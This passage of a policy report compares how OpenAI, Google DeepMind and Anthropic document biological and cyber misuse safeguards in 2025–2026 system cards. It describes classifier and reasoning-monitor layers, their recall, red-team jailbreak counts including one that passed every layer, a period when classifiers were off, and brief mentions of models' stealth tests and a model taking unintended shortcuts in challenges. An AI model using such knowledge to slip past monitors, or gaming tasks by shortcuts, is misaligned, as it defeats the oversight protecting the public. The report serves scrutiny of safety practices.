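None of these results decided the classification. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together bring a model over the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that this model had crossed it. It treated GPT-5 as High mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates. GPT-5 scored about the same as o3, so the scores alone do not explain why GPT-5 needed the safeguards and o3 did not. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review from the week after the agent's release,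 similarly complains that OpenAI had never explained why o3 gave novices no meaningful help despite outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists in their own specialties, and that it was unclear what results would concern the company.

### From a suspicious question to a banned account

OpenAI's threat model covers novices who might use the model to acquire or make a known biological threat, and experts who might use it to create or modify one. OpenAI worked with outside biologists to map the steps an attacker would have to complete, and concluded that the attacker would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites this as a reason for some optimism because it makes detection and intervention feasible.

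The safeguards depend on three categories of content. "Weaponization" covers help with no likely legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. "High-risk dual use" covers detailed help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying any self-replicating biological agent, including help with vaccine research. "Low-risk dual use" covers general explanations.

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to refuse weaponization requests and to answer dual-use questions, such as how to modify a virus, only in general terms. It also trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, which is based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user seems malicious.

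If the model gives a detailed answer anyway, a system of two automated monitors can still block it. A fast topical classifier checks only whether the exchange concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor, which is a language model, assigns the answer to a category that determines whether the user may see it. The monitors cover all traffic and check the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer. OpenAI describes no equivalent classifier for chemical weapons, although the High category includes them.

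OpenAI also scans conversations to find users who are trying to build a biological threat. Staff and biology experts review suspicious accounts, ban users and, in extreme cases, may contact the police. GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. The end users of those products are the developers' customers, so OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets it block one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI can also hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it, and may require developers to give payment or identity details.

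### How well the separate parts work

The cards report how often the trained models answer safely without the monitors. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, ChatGPT agent answered safely 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.9 per cent for the older o4-mini. On a sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic, ChatGPT agent scored 96.9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 92.1 and 95.7 per cent on the same two sets, and o3 scored 82.9 and 89.9 per cent. OpenAI says the other safeguards have to deal with the remaining unsafe answers.

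OpenAI reports the monitors' recall (the share of target material they catch) and precision (the share of flagged material that is target material). The topical classifier had a recall of 96.0 per cent and a precision of 73.7 per cent on a sample resembling real traffic. Its false alarms do little harm because they only send an exchange to the reasoning monitor.

The reasoning monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the material it should have blocked. Its precision was 64.7 per cent, so about a third of what it flagged in the test was acceptable. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard by including borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor. Biologists labelled all the test material. The monitor probably catches a larger share of ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI does not report the number of test items or the share of legitimate biology questions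 that the monitor blocks in real use.

Neither card gives a combined figure for the layers. If both recall figures held for the same exchanges, the two monitors together would catch about 80 per cent of harmful ones (0.960 × 0.838). If the monitors also failed independently of the agent's training, about 2.4 per cent of the red-teamers' prompts would produce a harmful answer that reached the user. But the layers are unlikely to fail independently, since a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. Readers also cannot rank OpenAI's 83.8 per cent against the 99.7 per cent that Anthropic reported for Opus 4's classifiers, because the companies used different test sets.

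OpenAI had set a much higher standard in public. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, called for "near perfection", and Dataconomy quotes him as saying that 99 per cent would not be enough. He also expected human reviewers to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed, so a monitor with 84 per cent recall doesn't by itself contradict him. Human review would have to make up the difference, and there is little evidence that it would. When OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, every active red-teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. The card omits the number of red-teamers and how long each ban took.

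### Attacks on the combined safeguards

Red-teamers attacked the layers together, although often in early versions.

| Attackers | Target | Effort | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with biosafety-related doctorates | ChatGPT agent with early monitors | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
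| UK AI Security Institute | o3 with early safeguards, then early versions of the agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| 19 people with biology doctorates | GPT-5 through the API | About 380 hours | 46 reported jailbreaks, three with practically useful content |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours | One possible route past the monitors, with much worse answers |
| Participants on the testing platform Gray Swan | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreaks (0.98%) |
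| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5 and its safeguards | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer |

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI patched the seven universal attacks. It also either patched each of the 16 serious submissions or decided on review that the content was allowed. The British institute had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the written policy and the monitors' reasoning, so its results are better evidence of whether the system had weaknesses than of how easily a novice would find one. As AI Lab Watch points out, once OpenAI had fixed the known vulnerabilities, outsiders could not tell how hard it was to find another. A count of new attacks on the patched system would have helped, but in the July card OpenAI promises only that the institute will test it.

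The GPT-5 results are harder to interpret because OpenAI ran some of the checks after the attacks. It took 60 examples from the Gray Swan jailbreaks and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors. It also says the monitor would have blocked the three useful jailbreaks from the API campaign. But a prototype of the monitoring system was, by OpenAI's account, running during that campaign, so it is unclear whether the 46 reports describe the model alone or the model with working monitors. Like Anthropic's replay of old attacks on its new classifiers, these checks gave attackers no chance to adapt.

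When OpenAI published the GPT-5 card, it was still patching the jailbreak that passed every layer. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would trigger many flags and eventually be banned. The disclosure is candid, but it means the case for release then depended partly on account enforcement, the layer with the least evidence. For vulnerabilities not yet fixed, the card refers readers to its section on remaining risks, which lists general categories such as "risks in the API" but no specific weakness.

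### A one-hour quiz and a threat lasting months

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes on making abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, with or without the agent. On abrin they averaged 44.7 per cent without it and 50.5 per cent with it. On anthrax the averages were 37.8 and 36.9 per cent. The groups had 33 to 48 members each.

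OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign of one that size. A smaller benefit is still possible, particularly for abrin. The study did, however, test the whole product.

Both cards cite this result as evidence that users are unlikely to extract dangerous knowledge gradually, by combining harmless-looking answers from several sessions. An hour-long quiz can't show that, because OpenAI's own threat model assumes weeks or months of questioning and includes experts, who might need fewer answers than a novice. The GPT-5 card relies on the result without describing a new novice trial.

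OpenAI's broader claims have a similar tension. The system card states that with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Later it accepts that someone may find an unknown universal jailbreak, but argues that the risk is "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks are hard to find, offenders may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expects to discover and fix those that become public. This second argument is more modest and easier to defend, but if someone finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, account enforcement is the only one of these protections that still applies.

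In his July review, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, called the assumption that users cannot persistently jailbreak the system the shakiest in OpenAI's case. He expected banned users to come back with other accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this but gives no results for them. In August he concluded that OpenAI had decent evidence but not a full safety case, which seems fair. The cards show a working set of defences and a good deal of hostile testing, but they do not connect the results to an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

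### One paragraph on stolen weights

Monitoring and bans would not hinder someone who stole the model's weights, so OpenAI's framework also requires security controls for a High model. Both cards describe these controls in a few nearly identical sentences. OpenAI says it combines access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, with internal teams for threat detection and insider risk. It reports no test or audit of these measures and, unlike Anthropic, does not say which attackers they should stop.

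Stein-Perlman called the July version "one vacuous paragraph". He noted that OpenAI did not explicitly claim to meet its own High security standard, and that the standard was so vague that an outsider could hardly disprove such a claim. In August he again found nothing substantive on security. In AI Lab Watch, he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 on a scale whose top level, SL5, means protection against states. He thought current models needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. His guess may be wrong, but there is no information in either card that could correct it.

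### What readers can check in a combined card

Having the capability tests and safeguards in one document lets readers compare them. SecureBio gave GPT-5 a task that combined designing DNA fragments with evading the screening of DNA orders. The version without refusal training scored 0.579 out of 1, slightly above o3's 0.493. The version with safeguards refused every prompt in this and the other agent and long-form tests, although SecureBio reports no jailbreaks in the DNA task. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, refusals were rare or absent, so the protected model still answered virology questions that most experts get wrong.

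The August card also shows which evidence is new. OpenAI repeated its capability tests for GPT-5 but reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent and reprinted their July scores without retesting them. Relying on the old scores is reasonable for the topical classifier, which only has to recognise biology, but less so for the reasoning monitor, which now had to judge answers from a model trained to respond differently. The later red-teaming partly addresses this weakness. Readers still need the July card for the full threat model and the procedure for repairs.

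Applied to the two cards together, the eight questions give these ratings:

| Question | Biological ability | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fully: versions with and without refusal training | Partly: release candidate for the agent's training, early versions in much of the red-teaming |
| Method | Fully: question sets, graders and settings | Partly: types of test, with few details of the attacks |
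| Trials | Fully: number of questions, ten runs for SecureBio's GPT-5 tests | Partly: hours and attempts for red-teaming, no test-set sizes for the monitors |
| Baseline | Fully: experts and earlier models | Partly: earlier models for the training, none for the monitors |
| Result and uncertainty | Fully: scores with their spread | Partly: many rates, few margins of error |
| Pass mark | Partly: expert scores, but no score that means High | Partly: one for the topical classifier, none for the reasoning monitor |
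| What would change the conclusion | Not at all | Partly: assumptions to revisit, without triggers |
| Outside check | Fully: SecureBio, with its scores | Fully: FAR.AI and the UK institute, with their main findings |

The Future of Life Institute's inventory supports the first rating for GPT-5 because it records that the final tests used the version OpenAI released. The cards contain no answers to the eight questions about the security of the model weights.

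The capability side has no clear pass mark either, unlike in Anthropic's card for Opus 4. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the framework left the required level of assurance against misuse very unclear. The framework requires staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so these presumably exist in the internal Safeguards Report. The public cards include one of them. OpenAI tuned the topical classifier to catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content, and it caught 96 per cent. For the reasoning monitor, which makes the harder decision, the cards give 83.8 per cent but no target.

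## From Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 4 Argon: Google DeepMind's model cards and safety framework reports

In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Like OpenAI, Google described the capability tests and safeguards in one document. Since releasing Gemini 3 Pro that November, it has divided this material among three kinds of document.

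The model card briefly describes a model's training, uses, limitations and ordinary content safety, and summarizes the tests for severe risks. The Frontier Safety Framework report contains those tests in full, along with the threat models behind them and a section on mitigations, Google's usual word for safeguards. A separate page explains how Google ran the general benchmarks in the card.

Google writes a framework report for only some of its models. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans". Read literally, this means the reports give results for the capability tests but only plans for the safeguards, which fairly describes what Google published in 2025.

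### Deep Think and the threshold it may have reached

Google's framework sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, to give warning before a model reaches that level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, and Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level too. At the time, a model reached that level if it could significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

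Most of the evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through the steps of an attack with the model, then estimated how much it would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google named this exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for its finding, but did not publish the experts' estimates. It charted the model's scores on three public sets of biology and chemistry questions, averaged over 100 runs, and Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on all three.

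The cyber results are easier to check. Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy hacking challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google also reported how many attempts the model had at each, and that the version tested was a preliminary one that differed slightly from the release.

The card describes "model-level and system-level interventions" that stop the model from giving dangerous answers, along with limits on how fast people can use it. An automated system reviews conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers, including CBRN experts, who can have an account disabled. Red teams test the protections against jailbreaks.

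Stein-Perlman correctly noted in AI Lab Watch that Google did not mention classifiers that block harmful outputs. The closest reference in the card is to "safety filtering", which it lists among measures for ordinary content safety, covering subjects such as hate speech and bad medical advice. Google also mentions "realtime" mitigations in passing but does not say whether they are classifiers.

His wider verdict, that Google had revealed almost nothing about its safeguards, is slightly harsh on their design, since the card does explain the offline monitoring, but it is accurate on their effectiveness. Google claimed that its interventions make it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information, but gave no block rate, no number of red-teamers and no account of what they found. The one figure relevant to false positives covers the model's general behaviour, not how often the CBRN safeguards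 block a legitimate biologist. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe, and Google acknowledged that it sometimes refused harmless requests.

Google's claim that its safeguards were sufficient depended on an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. Google said the measures in the safety case "address the risks we have identified". It withheld its threat models to prevent misuse, but gave no reason for leaving out the safeguards' test results.

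Google said its security against theft of the model weights already met SL2, the level its framework required. Stein-Perlman found this claim entirely credible, though Google had not justified it, but he wanted SL3, one level higher.

### Gemini 3 Pro's results by domain

Google revised its framework in September 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the new model had reached none of the critical levels.

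| Domain | What the critical level requires | Gemini 3 Pro's main results | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, generally without enough new or detailed information | Not reached |
| Cyber attack | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 11 of 12 hard challenges, none of 13 newer and more realistic ones | Reached |
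| Harmful manipulation | Systematically changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | More effective than flashcards on most measures, but no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached |
| AI research | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost, or having substantially sped up AI progress | Better than Gemini 2.5 models on research tasks, but well short | Not reached |
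| Misalignment (exploratory) | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | 1 of 4 stealth challenges, 3 of 11 on situational awareness | None given |

The cyber section is the most informative. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, although in two cases it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcuts, and counted both. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of the 13 newer challenges, which simulate a complete attack, from reconnaissance through several break-ins. Google concluded from this that the model was below the critical level. It also warned that the comparison between generations is not exact, because Gemini 3 Pro had better tools than older models.

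To test for manipulation, Google ran an experiment with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot, while others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured whether their opinions shifted and whether they would then donate money or sign a petition.

Google reports its CBRN findings mostly in words rather than numbers. Experts compared the model's help with that of a web search and found that it largely saved time. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial of whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with physical tasks. It called the results a useful signal but didn't report them. Google doesn't name its outside testers.

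In the report, Google also settled whether Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL). It said that later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met", but did not publish the analysis. The definition of the CCL had meanwhile changed. Under the September framework, it depends on how much harm a model would add in the real world, whereas the earlier framework put more weight on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on a set of laboratory questions, especially those on cloning DNA, where Deep Think had been the best Gemini model, but its virology score did not change significantly. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under the new framework, although Deep Think had reached it under the old one.

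The new definition does not necessarily lower the standard, because expected harm is closer to what the framework is supposed to prevent, and a model can answer more questions correctly without giving a would-be attacker the missing details. But an outsider cannot tell how much of the change in the finding came from the model and how much from the definition.

### What Google said about the mitigations

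Safeguards take up less than two pages of the 25-page report. Google wrote that it deploys "multiple guardrails", which "may include query filters that guide the model's responses to certain inputs", as well as fine-tuning and input filtering. Because Google wrote "may include", readers can't be sure that Gemini 3 Pro has any particular one of these. The only classifiers Google DeepMind mentioned protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

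Google's explanation of which answers the model should give is clearer than anything in the Deep Think card. Google wants to block answers that give concrete help with an attack, and to allow those that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. In cyber security, for example, the model may analyse publicly known vulnerabilities. The explanation describes the policy that the safeguards should enforce, but not how reliably they enforce it.

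Google said that internal and external red teams continually test the mitigations, and that outside testing had confirmed that its approach was effective. It judged that the cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed". It also said it had used its model of cyber risk to estimate how effective its mitigations were, but the report does not include an estimate.

### Why a finding below the threshold matters

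Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level, so Google could release it based on its capability results, without a safety case. Google kept safeguards on the model as a precaution, but its justification for the release did not depend on them. The framework set no standard for these safeguards, so Google had no reason under the framework to show that they worked.

The two documents from 2025 fit this explanation. In August, Google mentioned a safety case, described its monitoring of users and its power to disable accounts, and named a security level. The November report omits all of these, although it is longer and more detailed on capabilities. Google may well have kept the same measures.

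Reporting less about safeguards is reasonable if a model can't meaningfully help with an attack, because its filters then matter little. That argument is weaker for cyber attacks, where Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold and Google claimed that its mitigations substantially reduced the risk. The argument also assumes that the capability finding is right. Google makes that finding by expert judgement, so the same internal decision that clears the model also means the company doesn't have to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI, by contrast, rated GPT-5 High as a precaution and published a chapter of safeguard tests as a result.

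A finding below the threshold can explain the thinner description in November. It can't explain why Google published no measurement of Deep Think's safeguards in August, even though it treated that model as possibly dangerous.

### The yardstick applied to the 2025 documents

The ratings below cover both the Deep Think card and the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, except in the cyber column, which covers only Gemini 3 Pro.

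| Question | CBRN ability | Cyber ability | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Fully: a preliminary Deep Think, mostly an earlier Gemini 3 Pro | Fully: the final version | Not at all |
| Method | Partly: named question sets, but secret threat scenarios | Fully: types of challenge, tools and rule for success | Partly: red-teaming, with no account of the attacks |
| Trials | Partly: 15 experts for Deep Think, no number for Gemini 3 Pro | Fully: 25 challenges, up to 75 attempts at each | Not at all |
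| Baseline | Fully: web search and earlier models | Fully: earlier models | Not at all |
| Result and uncertainty | Partly: charts of scores, but only words on uplift | Partly: 11 of 12 and 0 of 13, with no margin of error | Partly: "substantially reduce", with no figure |
| Pass mark | Partly: a definition in words | Partly: an alert threshold, with no number | Not at all |
| What would change the conclusion | Partly: new tests if abilities grow | Partly: new tests if abilities grow | Not at all |
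| Outside check | Partly: anonymous testers, findings summarised | Partly: anonymous testers, findings summarised | Partly: external red teams, without their findings |

Google reports dangerous capabilities in more detail than safeguards, and the gap is wider than in the Anthropic and OpenAI documents from the same year. It is widest in cyber security and smaller in biology, where Google reports capabilities less exactly. Google still identifies the tests it used to judge biological ability, but it gives no results for the safeguards.

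### Short cards between the long reports

Google's next cards referred back to the Gemini 3 Pro report or to each other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, relied on the framework tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Google reran the tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, but published only a summary. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains in AI research and misalignment tests without giving details.

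The 3.5 generation consisted mainly of smaller models. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 3.5 Flash card to 19 May 2026 and the 3.5 Flash-Lite card to 21 July. It lists no card for Gemini 3.5 Pro. That summer, The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that 3.5 Pro was still in training. In July, Google's frontier safety page had only one framework report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

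Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card bases its assessment of severe risks on the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's known limitations and acceptable uses. By August, someone looking up the limitations of Gemini 3.7 Flash had to go from its card to the one for 3.6 Flash, then to 3.5 Flash and then to 3 Flash.

Safeguards did change during this period. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes Google as saying that 3.6 Flash came with "enhanced Frontier Safety safeguards" against CBRN and cyber misuse. Under known limitations in the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card, Google DeepMind wrote that it was working on jailbreak resistance and had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". It repeated the sentence in the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card a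 month later. Google doesn't explain in that sentence what it strengthened or how much harder jailbreaking had become.

### The reasons Google gave for brevity

Google's main stated reason is that model cards and technical reports have different purposes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that cards were for essential information and that the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family. A spokesperson told Fortune that fuller safety reports would also come once per family. A critic quoted in the article objected that a version of a model adapted for coding or cyber security can behave very differently from the original.

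The policy is defensible for capability tests when a new model is smaller or weaker than one Google has already examined. It works less well for safeguards, which a company can change at any time. Google had strengthened safeguards by July 2026, after it published its only framework report, so a reader who followed the references back would have found a description of an older set.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes more than its predecessors, but the additions the company singled out were about training data, distribution and intended uses, not measurements of how well the safeguards work. Neither the Deep Think card nor the Gemini 3 Pro report gives a reason for withholding those measurements.

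### Gemini 4 Argon's longer report

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next large model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. Google at first limited access to vetted cyber defenders and wanted to strengthen its protections before a wider release. It named misuse as one of four areas that needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's index gives the same date for the model card.

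The Gemini 4 Argon model card has 14 pages, and the accompanying report has 217. In thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes the main finding, that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". These include the critical levels for cyber uplift and for CBRN uplift in biology, and a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google introduced tracked levels in April 2026 to prompt assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. Tracked levels could also make a finding that a model is below a critical level less consequential, since they give Google a reason to examine its safeguards earlier.

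Google described its safeguards more fully over time. Mowshowitz lists several kinds of classifier, probes of the model's internal activity, pattern-matching rules, and monitors of its written reasoning. Fourteen months after Deep Think, Google had supplied the basic fact that Stein-Perlman found missing. Mowshowitz still considered the account vague and attributed this to trade secrets.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a chapter on testing the safeguards against misuse, which neither 2025 document had. According to its contents list, the report has 34 pages on the model's capacity for misuse, 5 on the design of the mitigations and then 8 on these tests. Half of the chapter is about coverage, presumably whether the safeguards recognise the full range of requests they should stop, and the other half is about resistance to attack, starting with how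 Google measures the severity of a jailbreak. The coverage tests are for cyber and CBRN misuse, while the headings on attacks mention cyber, chemical and biological harm but not radiological or nuclear. The report has a heading for independent testing under each of the three misuse capabilities, but not under the safeguards.

Argon's report describes its methods better than the 2025 documents, which offered a sentence or two about red-teaming. The extra pages don't guarantee better answers to the yardstick's other questions. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but often found scores he couldn't interpret, which suggests that baselines or pass marks were missing. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. His clearest example of this concerned sycophancy rather than misuse.

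Google said it expanded the report because capabilities are advancing quickly, which in its view requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public". Google's thresholds may also have played a part because, as in 2025, the tests of safeguards appeared with a model that Google could no longer place comfortably below them. But the report also grew in areas that have little to do with misuse, such as the model's alignment, so the thresholds are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

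Tests of the filters also don't apply to some of Argon's users, because Google said it would give trusted defenders and its own staff a version without the cyber guardrails. Preventing misuse by these users depends on whom Google gives access to and how closely it monitors them.

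## Claude Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5: Anthropic's 2026 cards and risk reports

Anthropic had already released two versions of one model in June 2026, nearly four months before Google announced Argon. Vetted partners who defend critical software received Claude Mythos 5, and the public received Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more classifiers. The system card for the two models describes attacks on the cyber safeguards at length. Most of the evidence about the biological safeguards is in Anthropic's risk reports, which began in February.

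### What the risk report took over

Since version 3 of its policy, Anthropic has used a system card to describe a new model and how it changes the latest risk assessment. The assessment is in the risk report, which also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in February and has a section on each of four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, and the production of new ones.

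The risk report also replaced the 25-page safeguards report that Anthropic published for Opus 4. Its February edition has about nine pages on the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons and the argument that they suffice.

| Safeguard | Anthropic's account in February 2026 | Figures newer than May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Anthropic has changed them repeatedly to make them more robust and cheaper to run, and refers readers to the 2025 report for the tests before release | None |
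| Offline monitoring | Anthropic gives it less priority because it was not "actionable enough" | None |
| Exemptions from the classifiers | Staff vet applicants manually; since November 2025, large organisations have had to request exemptions for individual employees | Up to 10,000 at one life sciences company and a few hundred elsewhere, besides US government users with security clearances |
| Bug bounty | Approved testers try to extract answers to eight harmful biology questions | Up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak; over 100 active testers a month on average |
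| Repairs | Anthropic has fixed every jailbreak it knows of except the latest, but more slowly than it had hoped | None |

The new figures show how many people test the classifiers and how many may bypass them, but not how well the classifiers work. Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before making a significant change, but it gives no results. The published block rate in this account is therefore still the 99.7 per cent from May 2025, although the classifiers have changed many times since then.

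The report provides a first check on Anthropic's 2025 forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be public on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak made public since the classifiers launched, which is better than it forecast. This result is more informative than another block rate because it covers most of a year of actual use.

It also depends on how hard Anthropic looked. The company does less of the offline monitoring that it listed among its measures in 2025, so it has to rely more on bounty hunters and on firms that search public and private forums. Anthropic conceded that when those firms found nothing in private forums, they might have failed to get into the right ones. Slow repairs are a separate weakness, because the 2025 argument relied on fixing jailbreaks before a novice could use them for long. Anthropic did not disclose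 how long the repairs took.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release.

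The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that a different disclosure was more serious. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. They were still not running on these conversations when Anthropic wrote its February report. In a footnote to that report, Anthropic said it would consider it worse than a public universal jailbreak if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, and that it expected such events to be rare.

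The comparison isn't exact, because the contractors were a smaller group than the public, and a conversation without a classifier is harmless if nobody asks for anything dangerous. But the episode illustrates a limit of the tests in the 2025 safeguards report. A block rate covers only the prompts that reach the classifier, so readers also need to know what share of a company's traffic the safeguard covers. Anthropic described one check of coverage in February. It regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to see whether the classifiers block the same content on each. Anthropic gave no results, and the check as described would not have covered the contractors' conversations.

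ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document from a security perspective, says that the gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons retroactively for the worse, though the risk was still no higher than "low". Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of periodic risk reports, changed his mind. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he called the August report a moderately positive update, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, because it had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

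He is right that a periodic report can disclose safeguard failures that occur after launch, whereas a card published on launch day can only forecast how the safeguards will perform. Readers still depend on the company to find and report those failures. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

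### Fable 5 and its fallback

In April, Anthropic restricted its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and software providers. To release the next one generally, it added classifiers that detect work on cyber security, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. According to the June card (Anthropic, 2026), when a classifier triggers in the company's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

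The cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic trained this second model on harmful cyber exchanges, disguised versions of them, and attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these allow large-scale misuse.

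Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in its lower tier of cyber risk, where large operations still need people, rather than the higher tier for models that can conduct complete attacks on their own and develop new techniques. It added the safeguards anyway because the test scores were so strong. Gemini 3 Pro was also below Google's critical level for cyber attacks, but Google had published no measurements of its safeguards for that model. A company can therefore still report a good deal about safeguards when its model falls below the threshold.

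### Translating a block into a capability score

A block rate measures how often a safeguard intervenes, but not how much it reduces what an attacker can do with the model. A company that has two versions of a model, one with safeguards and one without, can measure that reduction by running the same capability tests on both and comparing the scores.

In the June card, Anthropic made half of this comparison directly, by testing Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. It also found that Fable 5's classifiers triggered consistently on all the cyber tests. It inferred that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8, so it published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

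| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16, towards a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which the model gained at least some control over what a program writes to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known software vulnerabilities reproduced at the first attempt | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
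| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

On this reasoning, the safeguards remove most of the model's ability to exploit Firefox but hardly any of its ability to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. The effect depends on the fallback model as well as the classifier. When a classifier triggers, the attacker gets Opus 4.8, an older model that is nearly as good at some tasks. Anthropic turned off Opus 4.8's own cyber safeguards for the ExploitBench comparison, so the score in practice could be even lower.

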